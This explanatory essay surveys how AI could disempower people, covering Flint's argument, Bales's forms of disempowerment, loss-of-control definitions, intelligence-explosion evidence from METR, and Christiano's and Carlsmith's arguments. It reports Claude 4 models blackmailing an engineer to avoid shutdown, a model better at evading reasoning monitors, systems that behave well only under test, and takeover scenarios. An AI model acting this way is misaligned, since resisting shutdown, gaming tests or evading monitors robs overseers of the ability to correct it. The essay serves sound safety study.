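# How people could lose the power that AI and other improvable systems first give them

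## What power would people gain first, and what would count as losing it?

Human disempowerment is a condition in which people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers several possible futures: AI systems might take power for themselves, automated companies and governments might stop serving the public, or a small group might use AI to rule everyone else. Samuel Butler raised the worry in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and Alan Turing cited the book in a piece published after his death, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes.

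Most of this literature is about the moment when people lose power. But the same technology first makes them more powerful, and what they stand to lose depends partly on what they gain at that earlier stage. In 2021 Alex Flint, an independent researcher, published an argument about that stage. He assumes very little, and nothing about whether AI will have goals, whether progress will be fast or slow, or whether there will be one powerful system or many.

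### Systems that need people, and systems that would not

Flint calls a human-made system powerful if its specific design has large effects on the future, so that a small change in the design has much larger consequences. Courts, financial markets, governments and the arrangements through which states cooperate are all powerful in this sense.

Every such system so far has needed people as working parts, which Flint calls building-blocks. If every judge, lawyer and clerk vanished, a new lawsuit would go nowhere, because nobody would serve the summons on the other side. Google's search engine also needs people, even though no employee handles individual queries. People maintain its software, the data centres, the power generators and the internet routers, and if they all stopped work, the search engine would eventually stop too. Flint claims only that these systems do not run without people.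 Being a building-block does not generally give a person a say in what the system does. A court clerk, for example, cannot shut down the courts, and what the courts do need not serve the clerk's interests.

Machines that do run unattended have had no power of their own. The Curiosity rover performs a few basic functions on Mars without help, but it affects the future only through the people who collect and share its data. Some AI agents, which plan and act over many steps with little supervision, have since become slightly more independent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes agents that earn money through cryptocurrency transfers and use it to pay for their own operation. By Flint's test, such an agent still depends on everyone who keeps the servers and the electricity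 grid going, so it is closer to the search engine than to a system without human parts.

Flint argues that removing the people would add power because people are good at improving whatever they can tinker with, such as aircraft, clothing, cookware, plumbing and mobile phones. Somebody changes a detail, tries the result and keeps it if it works. After enough rounds the product is far better. Human minds have not been improved this way. Schools and professional training do improve judges and bankers, but nobody can copy a judge, adjust one faculty, run the old and new versions through the same thousand cases and keep whichever did better. With software that is routine. So as long as every powerful system contains people, each has at least one layer that nobody can improve in this way.

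Once a system has no human parts, engineers can work on every level of it. Flint observes that people tend to build the powerful systems they can and use them for their own ends, though they have sometimes coordinated to hold back, and that they usually improve things over years or decades. Systems without human parts should therefore grow more powerful over years or decades, and so should the people who direct them. Flint also argues that quick gains in human power raise the risk of catastrophe, but the argument that people should gain power does not depend on that claim.

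Flint leaves open how long people would keep the power. They might hold it for minutes before an AI that repeatedly improves itself takes over everything, for decades before they lose it to a web of AI services that nobody can understand, or until the end of the cosmos. The shortest duration fits badly with the rest of the argument. An AI that takes over within minutes is doing most of the improving itself, at a pace that doesn't depend on human tinkering, and people may have gained little worth losing by then. Flint presents the period of human gain as common to every scenario, but the case for a substantial one is arguably much better if progress is gradual.

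Flint also describes three kinds of system that could play this part. The first is a goal-directed agent, which people would deal with much as they deal with one another. The second is an institution that gradually sheds its staff as automation spreads from factories to government offices, banks and eventually courts, until AI is more like part of people's surroundings than a second species. The third is an emulation, a working software copy of a particular human brain, which would make it possible to modify human minds. People could lose power to each in a different way. An agent could pursue a goal that its owners reject. An automated bureaucracy could stop answering to the public once no official understands how it works, even if it has no goal of its own. Emulations would have interests of their own and might compete with the people they were copied from.

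### Why control comes into it

A more powerful system makes people more powerful only if they control it, meaning that they can direct it, change it and stop it. Flint's argument mostly assumes that they can. There is decent reason to expect this control at the start, because engineers cannot improve a system by trial and error unless they can alter it and withdraw versions that turn out worse.

This reason weakens as AI takes over the tinkering. Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly use AI internally to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, and warn that human operators may struggle to understand and verify this oversight. Engineers in that position can still withdraw a bad version, but they may not know which version is bad.

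*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It gives the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so stays hungry however good the harvest. On this view, commanding an AI system is one means of achieving goals among others. People could keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without commanding every AI involved in it. They could also lose that control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough. Losing control of an AI system is therefore different from losing the power to shape what happens, and the literature often moves from one to the other without showing how the first would cause the second.

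### Losing power

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales uses an old distinction between power over someone, which is the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise would not, and power to do things, which is the capacity for a broad range of actions. He is most interested in the capacity to build a flourishing life.

The distinction matters because AI systems could gain power without people losing any. When one party has illegitimate power over another, the other is worse off by definition. But one party can gain power to do things without making anyone else worse off. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and so can everyone the cure saves. The usual case for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns power to do things, so it does not show that people would lose if AI systems gained it. The gain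 that Flint describes is also mostly in what people can do, and need not come at other people's expense.

Whoever acquires land, energy or factories can leave others with less, because these are limited. Using power also changes the world everyone else lives in. Bales draws on the sociologist Heinrich Popitz's idea that people who plant trees or poison forests decide what later generations will be able to do. An AI system could determine people's options in the same way, without giving them orders.

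Bales then names three forms disempowerment could take. Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions, with the players' consent and for their good, has power over them but does not dominate them. Incapacitation undermines people's ability to get food and shelter, form friendships and build a decent daily life. In disenfranchisement, humanity as a whole loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

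One of these forms can exist without the others. In one of Bales's cases, people keep most of the Earth and live well on it while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and decide everything there. People have enough to eat and no machine gives them orders, yet humanity has no say in most of what happens. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment. A 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, which Chin and colleagues quote, describes people who are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". That description easily fits a starving or subjugated population, but it is harder to say whether it fits the comfortable people in Bales's case.

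Who loses power matters as much as what power they lose. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean that no human being, not even a dictator acting on a whim, plays a central part in steering civilisation. If a small group uses AI to seize power, nearly everyone loses power, but humanity is not disenfranchised in this sense. In an AI takeover, AI systems whose goals people would reject come to make the most consequential decisions, so the small group would lose power too.

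Talking about the power that "humans" gain hides this difference. The total power of all human beings could be at its highest ever when all but a few hundred people have lost theirs, so most people could lose power while humans as a whole are still gaining it. Chin and colleagues note more generally that control is relative to who holds it and at what level, so one party can control a situation in which another has lost control.

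### "Loss of control" in official documents

Governments and their advisers mostly write about loss of control rather than disempowerment. They differ in how they use the term, and their most important disagreement is over whether people could get control back.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording doesn't require the loss to last. The same paper quotes the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that Yoshua Bengio chairs and many governments back, which defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that the 2026 edition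 changed the ending, so that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The new wording would plainly apply if a government knew how to recover control but could do so only at ruinous expense, a case that was open to argument under the old wording.

California took another approach in Senate Bill 53, which it enacted in September 2025. According to AGORA's archive copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers must report any "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", normally within 15 days. The act sets the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 computing operations in training, but it does not define loss of control. A death or injury triggers the duty to report, even if the loss of control is temporary.

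These texts would classify the same hypothetical incident differently. An AI agent copies itself from a company's servers to rented machines abroad. Engineers take two days to find and delete the copies, at modest cost, and nobody gets hurt. Under the European wording, the company has lost control for two days. Under either edition of the International AI Safety Report, it probably has not, because it could regain control at modest cost. In California, the incident does not fall under the act's loss-of-control heading, though another part of the act might cover it.

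Suppose the officials in a welfare office approve every AI recommendation unread and no longer remember how to do the work themselves. They could switch the system off tomorrow, and on paper they can still direct it. Casper and Mindermann's definition of losing control keeps the older phrase about having no clear path back, but it explicitly includes people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. The office may already meet that definition.

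*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions and found no consensus on reversibility or much else. It then sorted cases by degree and left out human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature. That is reasonable for a guide to emergencies, but anyone who relies on such a guide will learn little about slow losses in which no single system misbehaves.

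The wide sense of loss of control is more useful for comparing different routes to a loss. In this sense, people lose the ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems, whether briefly or permanently, so we can ask of each route whether they could recover. Loss of control in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for disempowerment. A dictator may have perfect control of the AI used to oppress everyone else, and a company may lose control of a model for an afternoon with no effect on anyone's power.

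### Alignment, proxy goals and influence-seeking

Alignment is how far a system does what people want. Researchers often define it in terms of an AI's goals and values, but Casper and Mindermann observe that current work is about behaviour, since scientists largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. The word also applies to institutions. For example, a tax office that serves its own managers at the public's expense is badly aligned.

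A proxy goal is a measurable target that stands in for what people want. For example, developers who want a chatbot to give honest help, but train it to give answers that users approve of, may get one that panders to each user's opinions. The harder a system optimises for the target, the more any gap between the target and what people want matters.

Influence-seeking is a tendency to gain and keep power because power is useful for almost any goal. Money, for example, is useful to both a charity and a criminal. A system can therefore seek influence without valuing power for its own sake, and even if its designers didn't make power one of its goals.

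How far that tendency would go depends on the system's goal. Bales contrasts a program that has to advise on a single share purchase within the next minute with one that has to make as much money as possible, by any method and with no time limit. Controlling a country would not help the first program, but the second could always use more power. Ruling people by force might not be worthwhile even for a system with unlimited aims. It would gain from power over people only while their labour was useful or their resistance dangerous, and getting their labour through trade can take fewer resources than conquest. These limits would not apply to a system that sought only the resources people depend on, so Bales's argument about limited resources looks more robust than the one about subjugation.

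Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong, though not certain, if one grants several strong assumptions, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. The assumption that AI systems will far exceed people in relevant abilities looks less speculative now. Casper and Mindermann report that new models have abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and that AI has surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons. The assumption that some systems will have goals of unlimited scope has not gained as much support, and it is hard to see how it could while researchers cannot say what goals current systems have.

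### What to ask of each route

Flint's account covers how people come to hold the power, but not how they might lose it. They could lose it in quite different ways, which a few questions distinguish.

Losses of power differ in who holds the power afterwards and how fast they happen. AI systems, a handful of people or a rival state could end up with the power, or nobody could, if Chin and colleagues are right that disruption is enough for a loss. A loss within minutes leaves time only for responses that people have prepared in advance, while a loss over decades gives them time that they may not use.

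A seizure of power has plotters, whom others can identify and oppose. But Casper and Mindermann also describe a gradual route that nobody has to plan, in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

People might not notice that they are losing power while they can still act. An AI system that behaves well only when it recognises a test is much harder to detect than a coup that has begun. Casper and Mindermann report that AI systems' ability to recognise tests is already reducing trust in some safety test results.

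## Could the gain last only days or months?

The fastest way yet proposed for people to lose their power is an "intelligence explosion", which the British mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

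Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. In Flint's terms, the tinkering goes on, but people are no longer the ones doing it.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a system's speed of improvement depends on how much effort goes into it and how hard it is to improve. While people do the work, effort grows roughly as fast as a company can hire and buy computers. Once the system does most of the work, every improvement also adds to the effort behind the next one. Bostrom thought that if this happened fast enough, the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all opposition.

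A small lead can become decisive if the leader uses it to do research much faster. Suppose two companies are six months apart, and the leader's system begins to do ten years' worth of research in a year. By the time the second company reaches the same point, the leader has done five more years' worth of research.

### One system pulls ahead

The best-known version of the fast route involves a single system, and researchers often call it "brain in a box". In a world otherwise much like today's, a company trains a system that is better at AI research than its own staff and sets it to work on its successor. At first the staff review each proposal and test each new version. Then new versions arrive faster than anyone can test them and rely on ideas that nobody at the company has had time to learn. The staff can still approve or reject them, but they depend on results that the system itself reports.

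The system might have the wrong goal because its developers trained it towards a proxy, such as maximum production, or because training left it with an unrelated goal that happened to produce good scores. Either goal could give it a reason to seek power. If it did, it would use whatever put it furthest ahead of its opponents, perhaps breaking into computers, manipulating people or developing a new weapon.

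This scenario requires few mistakes by the rest of society. People would not have to ignore years of accidents or hand over the economy, because the takeover would be finished before there were any accidents to learn from. But the system would have to improve so quickly that no rival or government could catch up, and it would have to use its superior intelligence to gain control of a world in which people still run almost all the machinery. Only the company's owners and staff would gain anything first, and only while they still understood what they had built.

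### Several systems divide the world

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described how people could lose power quickly without any single winner in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, which commentators call the "flash economy", a fictional company releases free software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use it to build automated organisations that find business deals, broker them by email and keep a cut. There are dozens of these organisations by day 60. By day 90, many can predict the behaviour of human institutions, including the stock market, and many have started their own AI research programmes to get better at bargaining.

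Some of these organisations run anonymous news sites, which leak true information that makes companies more willing to deal with them. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. Within six months they are paying mining, construction and robotics firms to build well-defended factories. One organisation buys up property companies and starts giving away solar-powered houses. By the end of the first year it is giving away 100,000 a day, and most people are delighted.

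In the second year, three of the organisations begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. One expands faster than the other two, but the three agree to split the planet and the space above it into conical sectors, one each, to avoid a war. By the time people realise that none of this activity is meant to keep them alive, they depend on it and cannot stop it. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out.

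In Critch's story, people gain free housing and food for about a year, and that gain is one reason they fail to act. Governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the new organisations appear to be doing good. Shutting down one of them would achieve little, since its competitors would take over its business.

The two versions differ on whether the crucial breakthrough spreads. If one company keeps it secret, its system may get too far ahead for anyone to resist. If the breakthrough leaks or its inventors publish it, several systems can develop at the same time, and it may be that none can defeat the rest. Both versions assume that AI can go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months.

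### An illustration of runaway progress

A simple calculation can illustrate what that assumption involves, though it is not a forecast. The starting figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

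Six doublings turn 27 hours into about 1,700, or roughly a working year. At a steady 3.6 months each, they take 21.6 months. But if AI is speeding up its own development, each doubling might take less time than the last.

| Time taken by each new doubling | Six doublings | All later doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 21.6 months | No end date |
| 10% less | 16.9 months | Within 36 months in total |
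| 20% less | 13.3 months | Within 18 months in total |
| 20% more | 35.7 months | No end date |

In the third row, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the second 2.9 and the third 2.3. Each takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, so the total time never exceeds 3.6 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 18 months, however many doublings there are.

The 20% could arise if each doubling of the horizon also doubles the research effort that AI supplies, and the next doubling needs 1.6 times as much work as the last. It would then take 1.6 ÷ 2, or 80%, of the time the last one took. If it needed 2.4 times as much work, it would take 20% longer, and progress would slow down even though AI was doing all the research. So full automation produces an explosion only if research effort grows faster than research gets harder.

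Nobody has measured that balance well, and the model treats it as constant. The model also leaves out the supply of chips, experiments that take a fixed amount of time, and work that depends on other people. In the third row, horizons would become infinite in month 18, so something the model omits must slow their growth before then. A one-year horizon is also not the same as superintelligence. An AI system that completes a year-long software project half the time is comparable to a skilled contractor, though a company could run thousands of copies of it.

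### What the time horizons measure

METR pays experienced professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human time, and the agent's horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, when the best models had horizons of around 50 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

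A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The human times come from contractors who are new to the project, and someone who already knew the code could be much quicker. Most of the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which isn't true of most jobs.

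The figures for long tasks are especially uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 2.3-fold error in the starting point would shift the steady row of the table by a little over four months, which matters far less than the assumption about whether doublings get shorter.

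Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in horizons took less improvement in AI than it seemed to, although the relationship between task length and difficulty is fairly regular above 30 minutes.

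Perhaps the biggest gap is in judgement. METR's November update included more open-ended work, and METR's staff thought that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so a system could have a very long horizon on checkable tasks and still need people to direct it.

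### How much AI research does AI do?

OpenAI has published the most detail. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), it estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users.

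These success rates cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate, so they do not measure the share of all research that AI does. OpenAI warns that changes in what people delegate may explain part of the rise. The rates could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers delegate harder work as the agents get better.

People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with every central idea in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One said a person had the main idea, but it worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage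 in ideas for long.

Supervision is already getting thinner. Infobae reports that the average OpenAI researcher now runs the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May and more than anyone can follow closely. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI classes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In some tests, the model is also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

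Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI help makes the whole company faster. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best evidence so far that recursive self-improvement has begun in a weak form. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, also with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them and made few fully autonomous contributions.

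The public cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that informal staff polls suggested people were working up to 12 times faster, but that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. METR also cautioned that its index favours easily verified tasks, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

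Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes the sceptical case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Using the companies' internal data, he calculates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give figures 33 and 41 times as long. The gap would matter less if both measures were growing at the same rate, because a 32-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If that continues, the table overstates both AI's starting point and how fast it improves.

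Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause, but companies also spend on experiments, data and staff, which could still help explain it. AI is clearly speeding up AI research, though the size of the effect is uncertain. A company that moves twice as fast while people choose the direction is still well short of Good's explosion.

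### What could slow it down

Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and that takes chips and time. If they spend half of a project waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking could only double the pace. If they spend a tenth of it waiting, the pace could rise at most tenfold.

Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI progress, applies this kind of reasoning to METR's findings in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, the extra labour adds to total research effort, and the extra effort produces better models. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he previously believed. A shortage of compute would limit the second stage, and his view of that stage has changed only slightly. A doubling of the pace rules out the strictest claims about bottlenecks,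 including some he has seen economists endorse, but a shortage could still appear later. He is somewhat more optimistic about the returns to effort in the third stage, partly because new training methods made progress easier.

Davidson therefore expects full automation of AI research sooner, but still considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable. This reading of the evidence seems right, because a doubling of speed with people still involved is weak evidence of what would happen at ten times the speed, when waiting would take up most of the time.

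One reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. They can choose more promising ideas and test them on smaller models, so the same chips go further. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) describes an experiment by METR that gives some idea of how well AI could do this. Volunteers had already cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1% cost very roughly $2,500 in human work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on that. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, and beyond a budget of at most $3,300 people were better value. Newer models may well do better. Most of the human effort had gone into ideas that failed, so an AI with better judgement could save a lot of experiments, but judgement is where current models are weakest.

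METR saw no significant bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and is not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Davidson also takes seriously the possibility that some new methods may help only in larger training runs. In that case, progress in software would have to wait for more chips, however good the researchers were.

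Chips have to be physically produced, and the chip factories, power stations and mines this requires take years to build. Even a brilliant design does little to speed up physical processes such as concrete setting. Critch's flash economy depends heavily on factories that avoid this limit by copying themselves quickly. Each takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more a day, so one factory would become 60 million in ten days if they all kept going. No existing factory can build a complete copy of itself, even slowly. Without such factories, the story would probably take many years, and Critch takes no position on how fast it could really happen.

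People could still lose control even if construction is slow. Software can improve while running on existing chips, and a system that needs buildings can pay people to build them, as the automated organisations do in the story. A system that owns no factories could also become impossible to check.

By Flint's test, the system would still depend on its human building-blocks, because the electricity would fail if enough people stopped working. So on the fast route, people could lose the ability to check or correct the system within months but remain necessary to it for years. During those years they could still refuse to work for it, if they knew that they had lost control and could act together. Hiding the loss from them would therefore help the system keep them working.

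## How could AI systems that seek influence take power after years of useful work?

On the fast route, people would keep working for a system they no longer controlled only if they did not know they had lost control. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slower route, on which AI systems have little to hide for years because they do the work people give them and do it well. Paul Christiano is an AI researcher who helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible. The first part of his essay is about institutions that pursue measurable targets, and the second is about AI systems that seek influence.

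Early on, AI systems that seek influence gain it by being useful and looking harmless. They run services that earn money for their owners, and they give officials sensible advice so that the officials will consult them more often. People could benefit a great deal from this work, and for a long time. But each year of good service also gives people a reason to hand over more work, and they may later be unable to take some of it back.

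### Why good behaviour proves little

Developers train an AI system by making many small changes to it and keeping those that raise its score on a set of tasks. Christiano argued that once systems understand the world well enough to plan, this process can fail to distinguish those that seek influence from those that don't. Suppose two systems advise a health ministry. One tries to give good advice, while the other tries to gain influence and has worked out that good advice is the surest way to get it. Both give the same advice and get the same score, so developers cannot separate them by choosing the better performer.

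Stricter testing may not help, because if developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. A careless test for honesty may even favour the systems that are best at passing tests.

A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much depends on the test. Suppose that 5 of every 100 candidate systems seek influence, and that developers test them all repeatedly, discarding those that fail each round. If both kinds pass equally often, influence-seekers remain 5% of the survivors however many rounds there are. If influence-seekers pass 99% of the time and the others only 90%, because influence-seekers put more effort into the test, their share rises to 12% after ten rounds and 48% after 30. But if they pass only 80% of the time, because the test catches some of them, and the others still pass 90%, their share falls below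 2% after ten rounds. Even a quite poor test can help, as long as influence-seekers fail it more often than other systems do.

Christiano compared attempts to suppress influence-seeking to an immune system, and thought they would work only while the suppressor understood more than the influence-seeker. Once AI systems can outthink people, people will have to automate the checks too. The AI that does the checking will have been trained in the same kind of way and will have the same blind spot.

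People may already be losing some of this advantage. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

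### Reasons to expect such systems

The selection argument shows that influence-seekers could survive training, but not that training would produce any. Christiano said he did not know how often this would happen, and gave reasons on both sides.

The main reason to worry is that influence helps with a very wide range of goals, while few goals match the one developers intend. If training searches among all the systems that could do a job well, it may find more systems that seek influence than systems whose goal is just to do the job.

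The main reason for reassurance is that training modifies an existing system a little at a time. A system might learn to do roughly the right thing while it was still too simple to seek influence competently, and clumsy attempts would lower its score. Later changes would build on a system that was already trying to do what people wanted.

Christiano found this only partly comforting, because systems would eventually become sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. If a system still understood its intended goal imperfectly by then, making it slightly more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as improving its understanding. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

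Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned the wider worry into six premises about what will happen by 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what power would let them do.
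2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build systems of this kind that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Their power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost its power.
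6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% by May 2022. Because such an estimate multiplies six probabilities, two people who disagree only mildly about each premise can reach very different totals. To use illustrative figures rather than Carlsmith's own, if each premise had a 60% chance of being true given the ones before it, the total would be 4.7%, and at 70% each it would be 11.8%.

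The first premise looks much more likely than it did in 2021, and the second is no longer in much doubt, since companies already compete to sell AI agents. Christiano's argument about selection mainly supports the third premise, because it explains how a system with the wrong goal could look attractive enough to deploy. A company would have little reason to release a system that was visibly trying to gain power.

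A simpler argument is that if people build something more intelligent than themselves, they might end up in the position of chimpanzees. What happens to chimpanzees now depends largely on people, and the reason seems to be intelligence more than strength. Carlsmith cites Richard Ngo's 2020 version, the "second species argument", but considers this kind of argument suggestive and far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. It's also unclear how much of humanity's dominance comes from individual intelligence, since a lone person with no education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

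Carlsmith's most important objection to the comparison with chimpanzees is that they did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of the process that produces AI. Some of the worry remains, because an intelligent system with its own goals might work against anyone who tried to contain it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread. The comparison with chimpanzees is therefore weaker the better people can steer AI development, and researchers can study how well they do so.

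### How well does alignment training carry over?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence. In earlier tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took drastic action when a fictional company was about to shut them down, including blackmailing an engineer. In one example, a model reasoned that its main goal was to serve American interests, that being decommissioned would stop it from doing so, and that it therefore had to prevent the decommissioning. On the face of it, this is influence-seeking, because the model treated its own survival as a means to the goal it had been given.

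Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faces dilemmas similar to those in the tests and declines to misbehave. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour in the tests only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

These models looked much safer in situations that resembled their training, but this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call it risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

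Another kind of training did carry over. It used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so the AI never has to act on its own. The model improved as much on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and it did better in the audits. Much of the effect depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

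In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with stories about AIs behaving well also cut the rate of blackmail, from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted when some of the trained models then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour.

The results of the narrow training fit Christiano's argument well. Researchers selected for good behaviour and got models that behaved well mainly in the situations the researchers had checked. The advice data is more encouraging, because it suggests that the intended goal is easier to reach through training than he feared, at least when developers teach reasons as well as actions.

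The blackmail may also have been less sinister than it looked. Kutasov and colleagues think it came largely from a gap in safety training, which had mostly covered conversations rather than tasks done with tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model seems to have fallen back on acting like AIs in fiction, and it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model acting out a familiar plot could still do harm, but it would be unlikely to wait years for a good opportunity.

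The experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models, and the researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. They also say that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

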